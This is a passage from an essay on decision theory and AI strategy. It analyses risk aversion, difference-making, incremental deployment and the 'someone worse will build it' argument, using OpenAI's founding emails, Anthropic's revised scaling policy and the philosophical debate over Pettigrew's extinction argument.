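Competition tends to move developers down the table. "Incremental" describes the size of the steps, and a company can take small steps very quickly. If each company answers a rival's release with one of its own, the gaps between releases shrink, and together the companies may advance as fast as if they had openly raced. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would set a minimum gap.

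The rule for deciding whether to release a model also matters. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, argues that the company's statement on safety subtly favours releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). Under such a rule, a developer would release a model despite weak evidence of a flaw, however cautious it was about flaws it could prove.

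In the five-strategy example, incremental deployment turned a catastrophe into a middling future in 4% of cases, which left a 36% chance of catastrophe. The next table shows how incremental deployment ranks among the five strategies when that remaining chance is varied and the other four strategies' scores stay the same.

| Remaining chance of catastrophe | Risk neutrality | Buchak's rule, r(p) = p² | Middling future has utility 0.9 | Loss weight 2 |
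|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1st | 1st | 1st | 1st |
| 15% | 2nd | 2nd | 2nd | 1st |
| 36% | 4th | 4th | 2nd | 1st |
| 40%, as when standing aside | joint last | joint last | joint 2nd | joint 1st |

For people who judge outcomes, the rank of incremental deployment depends on how well the corrections work. Someone with a loss weight of 2 ranks it first if it does any good at all, however much danger remains, because it does no harm and the bolder strategies might.

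But a small added risk can erase this lead. Suppose the releases also spur rivals on, and so turn a very good future into a catastrophe in 1% of cases. The expected gain is still 2 points, but the expected loss is now 1 point, which counts double, so the score falls to zero, the same as standing aside.

### Why the attitude favours reliable gains

Unlike a loss weight, a square-root function also penalises the chance of achieving nothing.

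Greaves and colleagues illustrate this with Mustafa, who has $1,000 to give away. One charity distributes mosquito nets and another treats children for parasitic worms, and he thinks each has an even chance of doing no good in the long run. If he gives everything to one charity, he has a 50% chance of achieving nothing. Splitting the money lowers this to 25% if the two chances are independent. Under a square-root function, he would prefer an even split to giving everything to one charity, even if that charity did twice as much good as the other when it worked.

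Greaves and colleagues point out that an aversion to bad outcomes for the world wouldn't generally lead him to split the money. Splitting his $1,000 makes his own contribution more certain, but it does little to make the world's total more certain, because $1,000 hardly changes that total.

The same reasoning favours some benefits of incremental deployment over others. A company that releases a useful tool and fixes its faults can be fairly sure it has helped somebody, but its effect on catastrophe is far less certain. In the five-strategy example, the company averts a catastrophe, a gain of 50 points, in only 4% of cases. Under a square-root function, this is worth 0.04 × √50, or about 0.28, while a certain gain of just 0.1 points is worth √0.1, or about 0.32. A company with this attitude would therefore choose the certain gain over safety work that does twenty times as much good on average.

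### What happened to the ranking of charitable causes

In the Rethink Priorities study that opens with options A and B, Laura Duffy tested such effects on a larger scale by comparing donations for global health, animal welfare and the reduction of existential risk. She modelled two kinds of existential-risk project, risky and conservative. The risky kind has a larger average effect than the conservative kind, but is less likely to have any effect and more likely to backfire. For each, she assumed the benefits would last either 100 to 1,000 years or 10,000 to 100,000 years.

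She then applied three kinds of risk aversion: aversion to the worst outcomes, difference-making risk aversion, and ambiguity aversion. For the first, she used Buchak's rule with eight states of the world, which differed in whether hens suffered greatly, whether shrimp did, and whether an existential catastrophe destroyed the value of the future. For the second, she used several models, some of which count lower odds of a catastrophe as a benefit, while others count only a catastrophe actually averted.

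The scores below are powers of ten. A score of 4 means at least 10,000 units of benefit for every $1,000 donated, where a unit is roughly a year of healthy life, adjusted for risk. A negative score means the donation is worse than doing nothing. The units change with the method, so scores are comparable only within a column.

| Donation | Risk neutrality | Averse to the worst outcomes | Lower odds count, strong ambiguity aversion | Only averted catastrophes count |
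|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky project, longer benefit | 5 | 4 | −5 | −5 |
| Conservative project, longer benefit | 4 | 3 | 4 | −3 |
| Risky project, shorter benefit | 3 | 2 | −3 | −3 |
| Conservative project, shorter benefit | 2 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Mosquito nets | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The second and last columns assume moderate risk aversion. Aversion to the worst outcomes barely changes the order of these five. Under strong ambiguity aversion, both risky projects rank far below doing nothing, because they might raise the risk they are meant to lower, while the conservative projects keep their value. But if only averted catastrophes count, the conservative projects fall below zero too. A donor can be fairly confident that such a project slightly lowers the odds of a catastrophe, but the project will almost certainly not prevent one.

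It takes little risk aversion to produce this result. Suppose a donor would choose a chance of saving 1,000 people over saving 10 for certain only if that chance were at least 3%. A risk-neutral donor would require only 1%. According to Duffy's model, the first donor should reject all the existential-risk projects. If the donor's risk function raises probability to a power, that power is about 1.3, and the worse outcome of a coin toss counts only about one and a half times as much as the better one. That ratio is far below Buchak's reported limit of five to one.

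The figures deserve less trust than the pattern. Duffy describes many of the inputs as guesses or considered judgements, and her model of existential risk as simplified. She considers small donations at one moment and leaves out diminishing returns and side effects. Changing only the assumed length of the benefit changes a project's value about a hundredfold. She also didn't model any AI company's strategy. The study does show that a cautious project can fail this test, so an incremental release policy won't necessarily appeal to someone who wants to be sure of making a difference.

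### Preferring a worse prospect

Greaves and colleagues argue that this attitude conflicts with benevolence, by which they mean wanting the world to be better. Their first result is that it can lead someone to choose a stochastically dominated option, as the volunteer on the ridge did. Their main example uses a fair coin:

| Option | Value of the world if heads | Value of the world if tails | Difference made |
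|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 | none |
| A | 20 | 10 | +10 in either case |
| B | 10 | 20 + x | 0 if heads, 20 + x if tails |

Let x be a small positive number. B is better for the world than A. To see why, suppose option C gives 10 on heads and 20 on tails. A and C offer the same even chance of 10 or 20, so someone who cares only about the world has no reason to prefer either. B is the same as C on heads and better on tails, so she should prefer B to C, and therefore to A.

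Suppose a person is risk-averse about the difference she makes. Option A gives her a certain gain of 10, and option B gives her an even chance of 0 or 20 + x. If she values gains by their square root, A is worth √10 and B is worth half of √(20 + x), so she chooses A whenever x is below 20. The working paper gives this limit as 2.5, which appears to be a mistake. At x = 19, she chooses A even though it gives the world an even chance of 10 or 20, while B gives it an even chance of 10 or 39.

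The result holds for anyone who is strictly risk-averse about the difference she makes, provided that small changes in value never cause a sudden jump in her preferences. Any such person will choose A if x is small enough. Giving extra weight to losses would not by itself lead her to choose A, because B never causes a loss.

Option B helps only when the world is going badly, but then it helps a great deal. Much AI safety work is similar, and someone with this attitude may pass it over for a steady improvement that leaves the worst prospects worse than the safety work would.

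### Doing worse together

The second result concerns groups. Rio and Renzo each choose between a safe project and a risky one. The safe project saves two lives for certain but does harm equal to losing half a life. The risky project saves four lives or none, with equal probability. The same coin flip decides both risky projects, and one succeeds on heads while the other succeeds on tails, so if both people choose the risky project, exactly one succeeds.

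With a square-root function, the safe project is worth √1.5, or about 1.22, to each of them, and the risky one is worth ½ × √4 = 1, so each chooses the safe project whatever the other does. Together they do good worth three lives, although they could have been certain of saving four.

Both would agree that saving four lives is better for the world than saving three. But whichever of them saved nobody would wish they had chosen the safe project, because they wanted to make a difference themselves. Two AI laboratories could face a similar choice if exactly one of two new safety methods will work. They could each pursue a different method, but both might choose to make minor improvements to existing methods instead.

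Benevolent people can also fail to cooperate because they misjudge each other's plans, settle into a bad habit or disagree about the facts. Better information could solve those problems, but it wouldn't help Rio and Renzo, who already agree on every probability. Greaves and colleagues therefore attribute the pair's failure to their preferences. They prove that when people maximise the same expected value and agree on the probabilities, the combination of choices with the highest expected value is always stable, because no one could raise that value by changing only their own choice.

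Differences in outcome risk aversion can cause a similar failure. In another of their examples, with small numbers filled in here, Hong is averse to bad outcomes and Liu is risk-neutral. Where a cell has two figures, the two are equally likely.

| | Liu chooses A | Liu chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| Hong chooses A | 50 or 150 | 1 or 201 |
| Hong chooses B | 98 | 49 or 149 |

With a square-root function, Hong prefers B whatever Liu does, because it protects her from the lowest outcomes. Liu prefers B because it always has the higher average. They end up with 49 or 149, and would certainly have done better by one point if both had chosen A. Greaves and colleagues suggest that this may be a failure to coordinate attitudes. That explanation doesn't apply to Rio and Renzo, because their attitudes are identical.

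Rio and Renzo could solve their problem by caring about the difference they make as a pair. Greaves and colleagues ask why they should stop at two people rather than include everyone, and expect this reasoning to lead back to caring about the world. They also show that aversion to ambiguity about the difference one personally makes causes the same collective failure, though it needn't violate dominance.

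Greaves and colleagues don't conclude that such preferences are always wrong. They suspect that these preferences often come from a wish for meaning in one's own life, and they find it odd to seek that meaning through benevolence while choosing what is worse for the world. The final version of their paper appeared in *Philosophical Studies* in 2024.

### Two defences

A defender could accept that only the world's outcome matters and still use difference-making as a rule of thumb, because a company can often tell whether it has fixed a fault but can't tell how good the whole future will be. Similarly, people look after their own families partly because they know what their families need, and this may do more good overall than if everyone tried to look after everyone.

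The rule is safest to use when an action's effects don't depend on how the rest of the world is going. If two options meet this condition, the one whose worst effect is less bad can't be stochastically dominated by the other. The coin example fails this condition because option B helps exactly when the rest of the world is going badly. Many AI safety measures fail it too, since they matter mostly in worlds that would otherwise end badly. So the rule suits a decision about a minor product fault much better than a choice between incremental deployment and a slowdown.

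Another defence holds that being the cause of something good has value in itself. Suppose two people drive home drunk and one kills a child who runs into the road. Most people blame that driver more than the other, although both took the same risk. They also give more credit for a successful rescue than for an equally brave attempt that fails. If what a person actually causes matters morally, it makes sense to avoid actions that will probably achieve nothing.

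An example from Greaves and colleagues shows how the wish to make a difference can go wrong. A child is drowning and there is room for only one rescuer. Abdullah would do it better, but Jacinta jumps in first because she wants to be the one who saves the child. A defender of the wish could avoid praising her by saying it matters that someone makes a difference, whoever it is.

The preference for incremental work is weaker if a person wants humanity to make a difference, rather than wanting to make one herself. Suppose ten groups each try a different bold safety project with an independent 10% chance of success. Any one group will probably achieve nothing, but there is a 65% chance that at least one succeeds. Someone who wants to make a difference herself may therefore refuse to join any of them, while someone who wants humanity to make a difference can support all ten.

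### Repairing the attitude

Some critics sympathise with the wish to make a difference but object to measuring that difference against doing nothing. Suppose a company's release of an AI system is as likely to prevent a disaster in one place as to cause an equally bad one elsewhere. The world's prospects are unchanged, but a company that gives extra weight to losses will count the disaster it might cause more heavily than the one it might prevent. Since any large action has side effects that nobody can foresee, this could discourage almost any action, including the release of a modest AI system to millions of people. If the company instead treats its current plan as the baseline, the same bias discourages it from changing course.

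Four repairs try to remove the bias:

- An S-shaped function flattens large losses as well as large gains. A simple version takes the square root of a gain, and does the same for a loss but keeps the minus sign.
- A two-way comparison scores the strategy against standing aside, then scores standing aside against the strategy, and subtracts the second result from the first.
- Sorting is the percentile method behind the lined-up scores, and it respects stochastic dominance.
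- A random baseline replaces standing aside with a strategy drawn at random from those available.

The table applies them to the five-strategy example. Unless a repair changes the method, the loss weight is 2 and the results are independent. Incremental deployment keeps its original link with standing aside.

| Method | Race | Slowdown | Pivotal act | Incremental deployment | Stand aside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
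| No repair | −3 | −2 | −12.8 | +2 | 0 |
| S-shaped function | 1.58 | 1.33 | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0 |
| Two-way comparison | 45 | 30 | 24 | 6 | 0 |
| Sorting | 12.5 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Random baseline | −8.2 | −12.1 | −18.4 | −21.0 | −24.2 |

Every repair moves the race to first place, and none leaves incremental deployment higher than joint third. In the two-way comparison, the loss weight disappears altogether. If G is the expected gain, L the expected loss and λ the loss weight, the score is

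(G − λL) − (L − λG) = (1 + λ)(G − L)

which always gives the risk-neutral order. The random baseline has a different drawback. It can reverse the order of two strategies when a third becomes available, even if nobody would choose the third.

Under the S-shaped function, some of the old preference remains, but only for gains that are nearly certain. If incremental deployment made every possible future two points better, instead of averting a catastrophe in 4% of cases, its average benefit would be the same, but its score would rise from 0.28 to √2 (about 1.41). That would put it ahead of the slowdown and just behind the race.

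## "Someone worse will build it"

Many people who fear advanced AI build it anyway. They usually argue that if they didn't, someone less careful or less trustworthy would build it first. If that is true, a company can run a dangerous project and still leave the world safer than it would have been without the project.

### The argument at OpenAI and Anthropic

In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. He thought the answer was "almost definitely not", and that if it was going to happen anyway, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". A month later he proposed that they create the first general AI and treat safety as "a first-class requirement". The emails, collected in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, became public partly through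 a lawsuit between the two men.

They announced OpenAI that December. Two months later Musk wrote that Google's AI company DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that its victory would be "really bad news with their one mind to rule the world philosophy". He thought DeepMind's chance of success would likely pass 10% within two or three years, though perhaps not 50%.

Musk later wanted to make OpenAI part of Tesla. In an email quoted by Fortune (2024), he wrote that even with Tesla behind it, OpenAI would have only a small but nonzero chance of counterbalancing Google. Someone who strongly disliked the thought of achieving nothing would have found such a small chance a poor reason to join the race.

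Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, has used a similar argument to explain a change in its safety policy. In the 2023 version, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect in February, drops that promise. Anthropic argues that if one company paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and that responsible developers would lose their ability to do safety research, which is one reason to build frontier models. It adds that this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for.

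According to The Edge Singapore, Anthropic will no longer delay potentially dangerous development if it believes it lacks a significant lead over a competitor. Semafor quoted an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic (2026) also gives other reasons for the new policy: its tests often couldn't show whether a model had passed a danger threshold, governments had acted slowly, and one company might be unable to implement the strictest safeguards alone.

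### What the argument needs

The argument has four premises: someone will build the technology anyway, that builder is worse than me, my entry displaces them instead of adding another competitor, and I remain the better builder under pressure.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a rival is certain to build a system with a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe. A more careful company could build one with a 25% chance. If the rival gives up when the company enters, the risk falls to 25%. If both go ahead, and each system could independently cause the catastrophe, the risk rises to 55%. Entry therefore lowers the risk only if it displaces the rival more than half the time. Weakening the other premises makes this requirement stricter:

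| Assumption | How often entry must displace the rival |
|---|---|
| The rival is certain to build, and competition makes nobody less careful | More than 50% |
| The rival is only 80% likely to build | More than 71% |
| The rival is certain to build, and hurries if it isn't displaced, which raises its risk to 50% | More than 60% |
| The same, and the company hurries too, which raises its own risk to 35% | More than 85% |

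If the rival is only 80% likely to build and both companies would hurry, a company that enters raises the risk even if it always displaces the rival.

The first premise looks stronger now than it did in 2015, because several companies have since built powerful systems. But OpenAI is one of those companies and has influenced the others, so we can't tell from this what would have happened without it. Saying that someone will build it "anyway" also ignores when they would build it. If Google would have taken five more years without a new competitor hurrying it, the world may have lost five years of safety research. The pauses and postponements of 2026 show that leading companies can change their own pace, but not that they can stop everyone.

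Musk's belief that DeepMind was worse rested largely on his view of its head, Demis Hassabis. In a 2017 email listed by Internal Tech Emails, OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, wrote to Musk, "You are concerned that Demis could create an AGI dictatorship". Musk has since used the same argument against OpenAI. Hagy (2023) writes that Musk and Altman agree that AI could wipe out humanity, and that this is why they are racing each other. When several builders each believe that all the others are worse, at most one can be right. The differences between them may also be smaller than they seem, since Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of its own, although companies with similar frameworks may still act differently.

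The emails suggest that OpenAI's entry mostly added a competitor. Hiring a researcher away from Google is a kind of displacement. But on the day OpenAI launched, Altman heard that DeepMind was preparing "massive counteroffers" to OpenAI's recruits. The next day, OpenAI raised its founding salaries by $100,000 and asked the staff to promise to ignore other offers. Musk wanted the company to have a "high sense of urgency". Google stayed in the field, and by 2023 Musk had started another competitor, xAI. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, more teams usually mean more danger. Still, nobody can observe what would have happened without OpenAI, and Google might have become powerful enough to ignore everyone else.

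The evidence on competitive pressure is mixed. In January 2016 a correspondent warned Musk that publishing OpenAI's research might make the world more dangerous. Sutskever replied that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, but that sharing everything was the right strategy for now, at least for recruitment. So competition for staff was already influencing a decision about safety.

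Anthropic's change of policy is more direct evidence, because the company gave up a promise before the situation it feared had arisen. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders think this broke its commitments. But Anthropic also introduced stricter safeguards against chemical and biological weapons in 2025 without waiting for an agreement, and later in 2026 it postponed the main training of its next model. The premise also requires only that a company remain more careful than the rival it displaces, so a company could disappoint its supporters by breaking a promise and still satisfy the premise.

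If every company decides to pause only when it has a significant lead over all the others, at most one company will pause at a time, and in a close race none will. Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts that when companies have full knowledge of each other, they also take the fewest precautions in a close race.

### When a rival's victory is worse than extinction

The figures for displacement involve only catastrophe and its absence, so outcome risk aversion can't affect the choice. It can when a worse builder's victory is a separate outcome. Suppose, for illustration, that this victory is worth −100, extinction 0 and a good future 100:

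| | Worse builder wins | Extinction | Good future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand aside | 30% | 20% | 50% |
| Race | 10% | 61% | 29% |

Racing cuts the worse builder's chance by 20 percentage points but triples the risk of extinction. Racing has an expected value of −10 + 29 = 19, while standing aside has an expected value of −30 + 50 = 20. A risk-neutral company therefore narrowly prefers to stand aside.

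Under Buchak's rule with r(p) = p², standing aside is worth −100 + (0.7² × 100) + (0.5² × 100) = −26. Racing is worth −100 + (0.9² × 100) + (0.29² × 100), or about −10.6, so the risk-averse company races. It gives up much of its chance of a good future to make the worst outcome less likely. A slightly concave utility function has the same effect. If the worst outcome has a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1, the company races if extinction has a utility above about 0.51.

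Now suppose people would live tolerably under the worse builder, and its victory is worth +20. Extinction is then the worst outcome, and racing makes it much more likely. Standing aside beats racing by 56 to 31 under risk neutrality and by 32.8 to 9.8 under Buchak's rule.

So a risk-averse company may race or stand aside, depending on which outcome it thinks is worst. With these probabilities, a risk-neutral company races only if it values the worse builder's victory below −105. A company that follows Buchak's rule races if it values that victory below about −52. Both companies have to compare a political disaster with extinction, and they can't learn how bad a rival's rule would be from past AI races or safety tests. A company also has an interest in describing its competitors as tyrants.

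A company that counts losses twice (λ = 2) prefers standing aside even when the worse builder's victory is worth −100, because it gives extra weight to the good futures its race would destroy. If the results of racing are independent of the baseline, racing has an expected gain of 41.5 and an expected loss of 42.5, for a score of −43.5. If the good and bad cases coincide, the expected gain is 20 and the expected loss is 21, for a score of −22.

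### "It would have happened anyway"

A loss weight stops being much of a restraint when the company is pessimistic enough about what would happen if it stood aside. Suppose there are only two outcomes, survival and catastrophe, and the company's project would replace a rival's. The company's own project has a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe, independent of what would have happened otherwise. Let b be the chance of a catastrophe if the company stands aside. The race averts a catastrophe with probability 0.6b and causes one that would not otherwise have happened with probability 0.4 × (1 − b). It scores better than standing aside when

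0.6b > λ × 0.4 × (1 − b)

A risk-neutral company races if b, the chance that someone else would cause a catastrophe anyway, is above 40%. With a loss weight of 2, b has to be above 57%, and with a loss weight of 10, above 87%. However strongly a company dislikes doing harm, it will race if b is high enough. At b = 95%, its project causes a catastrophe in 40% of cases, but only 2% of cases count as its fault.

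The belief behind this excuse may be true only because others share it. Imagine three companies that each value their own success at 100, a rival's at 80 and catastrophe at 0. If nobody races, they develop AI slowly, with a 95% chance of a future worth 90 and a 5% chance of catastrophe. If any company races, the chance of catastrophe is 40%, no matter how many take part, and each racer is equally likely to come first.

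Each company expects the other two to race. If it stays out, the future is worth 0.6 × 80 = 48 to it. If it joins, it wins a third of the races that don't end in catastrophe, and the future is worth 52. If the same 40% of cases end badly whether or not it joins, joining does no harm by the company's own measure, and even a very high loss weight gives it no reason to stay out.

All three join the race and each gets 52, although each would have got 85.5 if all had held back. Together they raise the chance of catastrophe from 5% to 40%. Yet each can truthfully say that the danger would have been just as great without it, because the other two would still have raced. Each treats the others' decisions as a fixed baseline, and the others decided by the same reasoning.

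In this example, a risk-neutral company would also join the race, as would one averse to bad outcomes, so the trap isn't unique to difference-making. But a loss weight is supposed to protect others from reckless actions, and here it fails because several companies are reckless at once. Greaves and colleagues describe a similar collective failure, but here the companies could avoid it by changing their expectations. A company that expected the others to hold back would hold back too, since racing alone is worth only 60.

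Anthropic takes a step in this direction by making some commitments conditional on what its competitors do. It says it aims to follow its stricter, industry-wide recommendations when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. This could help if rivals made matching promises and could check each other's conduct. Otherwise each may wait for the others to go first.

### Choosing for other people

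A company that races also risks the lives of people who never agreed to it. Buchak argues that when we choose for another person, we should use that person's attitude to risk if we know it, and otherwise assume the most risk-averse attitude within reason. As Mogensen explains it, the idea is to take only risks that nobody could reasonably reject.

Buchak treats attitudes to risk differently from ordinary tastes. She thinks one can order chocolate ice cream for an acquaintance because most people like it, even though a sizeable minority prefers vanilla. But one shouldn't impose a dangerous gamble on the acquaintance just because most people would accept it, if a sizeable minority would not. She applies the same default to decisions that mainly affect future people, whose attitudes to risk nobody can know, and uses it to argue for strong action on climate change.

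Her default doesn't always favour holding back on AI, because it sets how much weight to give the worst outcome but leaves people to decide which outcome that is. Suppose the worse builder's victory is worth −100. At the five-to-one ratio that she puts near the limit of reasonable risk aversion, racing then scores about −20 and standing aside about −44. If that victory is instead worth +20, standing aside scores about 25 and racing about 5.

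### Pettigrew's challenge

The same kind of reasoning leads to a much more disturbing conclusion in Pettigrew (2022), *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* He offers this conclusion as a challenge to longtermism, the view that the most urgent priorities are ensuring that humanity has a long future and making that future good.

Longtermists usually argue that even a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction has enormous expected value. Pettigrew accepts their way of valuing outcomes but replaces expected value with Buchak's rule. His model has four possible futures, and one unit of value is a year of extremely happy human life. The last column shows the weight each future gets if r(p) = p^1.5:

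| Future | Value | Probability | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 32 million |
| Middling | 10¹¹ | About 99% | 98.5% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1% | 1.5% |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 6.7 million |

He then compares two imaginary charities. One lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000, and the other works for a peaceful, painless end to humanity and raises that chance by the same amount. The chances of the other three futures change in proportion. A risk-neutral donor prefers the first charity, which adds about a billion happy life-years on average.

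The donor who follows Buchak's rule prefers the second charity. Preventing extinction makes the happy and miserable futures more likely by the same proportion, so the choice depends mainly on which carries more weight. The happy future is a hundred times more probable, but the miserable one gets almost five times as much weight. With Pettigrew's figures, the ranking of the two charities reverses at an exponent of about 1.41. This is a moderate aversion to risk, since even at 1.5 the worse half of a coin toss counts less than twice as much as the better half.

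Pettigrew then extends the argument to donors who aren't risk-averse themselves. He describes a climber who leads seven others roped to her and has no time to consult them. They can go on to the summit and risk serious injury to everyone, or turn back. All eight agree on the probability and value of each outcome, but five would go on and three would turn back. Pettigrew thinks she should turn back, because a decision that could harm people should give extra weight to the more risk-averse among them.

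Buchak's default would let a one-in-a-million chance that someone is very risk-averse decide the matter. Pettigrew would instead combine everyone's attitudes to risk and give the cautious ones extra weight, so a government could still build nuclear power stations over the objections of a few very cautious citizens. But most people are fairly risk-averse, and he expects future people to be so too. If that is right, even a donor who enjoys risk might have to prefer the second charity.

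The result holds under large changes in the assumed probability of extinction, but it is more sensitive to what the donor values. At an exponent of 1.5, the donor switches back to preventing extinction if art, science and other achievements make the happy future between two and three times as good as the miserable one is bad. At 1.6, even eight times isn't enough. The result could also easily change if the charities can improve humanity's prospects as well as change its chance of survival.

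Pettigrew doesn't recommend that anyone act on the argument. He writes that many readers will take it as a reason to reject longtermist values or the ethical theory behind them, and that he doesn't know what to conclude. He hopes the argument will make people think more carefully about risk in moral decisions.

### The replies

Mogensen argues that Pettigrew's method doesn't really respect other people's attitudes to risk. His example divides the Allais puzzle between two people, Afryea and Beom-seok, who both have the common preferences in that puzzle and benefit equally from money. Someone draws one of a hundred tickets:

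| | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option E: Afryea | $1 million | $5 million | nothing |
| Option E: Beom-seok | nothing | $1 million | $1 million |
| Option F: Afryea | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Option F: Beom-seok | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Both prefer F for themselves. But E and F produce the same set of prizes whichever ticket comes up, and differ only in who gets them. Pettigrew adds up everyone's welfare first and applies the risk function to the total, so the two options come out equally good under his method. If the aim is to respect people's attitudes, it seems wrong to ignore a preference they share.

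The alternative is to apply each person's risk function to her own prospects and then add up the results. This favours F, but Mogensen thinks it fails when a choice affects who will exist. A person who exists in only some possible futures has no welfare level in the others, so her prospects have no defined value. He considers ways to repair the method, but one ranks a gamble lower merely because it might add someone with a life worth living.

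Pettigrew answers that only the choice of risk function has to be justifiable to the people affected, since theories of value and evidence settle the rest. Mogensen replies that this would hardly satisfy Afryea and Beom-seok. Pettigrew's method ranks E and F equally under every risk function, so their own risk functions make no difference to the ranking.

Mogensen's objection doesn't affect Pettigrew's first argument, because a donor who is risk-averse herself doesn't need to consult anyone else's attitude. The objection is also weaker against Buchak's default where AI would affect people who are already alive. They exist whether or not a company races, so it makes sense to ask how each of them would view the gamble.

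Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, doubt that there is much reason to adopt other people's attitudes to risk. They think a duty not to expose people to serious harm without their consent explains the climbing case better. That duty would also explain why a doctor who doesn't know a patient's attitude to risk may still perform a risky but beneficial operation if the patient has agreed to it. If they are right, the complaint against a company that races is that it imposes a danger nobody agreed to, and the exact shape of the public's risk function matters less.

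They add that present choices can affect the attitudes of future people. In their example, a woman can have a child in her unsettled twenties, who would grow up to be cautious and whose life is equally likely to be very happy or very unhappy. Or she can wait until her thirties and have a different child, who would certainly have a satisfactory life but would grow up to love risk. Whichever child she has, she should have made the other choice according to that child's attitude to risk, so both choices are wrong under the rule.

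Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also show that avoiding great risks isn't the same as avoiding great suffering. They imagine two planets that will either both become utopias, with a probability of 70%, or both become dystopias. Utopia is worth 100 per planet, dystopia −100 and extinction 0. Under r(p) = p², the inhabitants of one planet prefer extinction to this gamble. They can end their civilisation now, or wait for a technology that has a 50% chance of letting them end the other planet's too. Waiting would halve the chance of a dystopia there. Yet extinction now scores −2 and waiting scores −15.5, because waiting also halves the chance of a utopia, and squaring the probability cuts the weight of that outcome to a quarter. Someone mainly concerned with preventing suffering would wait.

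They grant that avoiding a long miserable future may matter most, but their most practical objection is that it is better to turn miserable futures into happy or middling ones than into extinction, whatever one's attitude to risk. They suggest working directly against dangers such as permanent totalitarianism and factory farming. Trying to hasten extinction could also backfire, because people are unlikely to choose it and the realistic routes include war and a rush towards advanced AI, which might leave humanity alive but powerless.

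The same objection applies to a company that races because it fears a worse builder. In the example where that builder's victory is worth −100, the company has only two options, and racing cuts the chance of that victory from 30% to 10% but makes extinction much more likely. Suppose the company could instead support an agreement, tighter security or controls on chips. If this turned some of the worse builder's victories into good futures and changed nothing else, the risk-averse company would prefer it to racing once the worse builder's chance of winning fell below about 24%.
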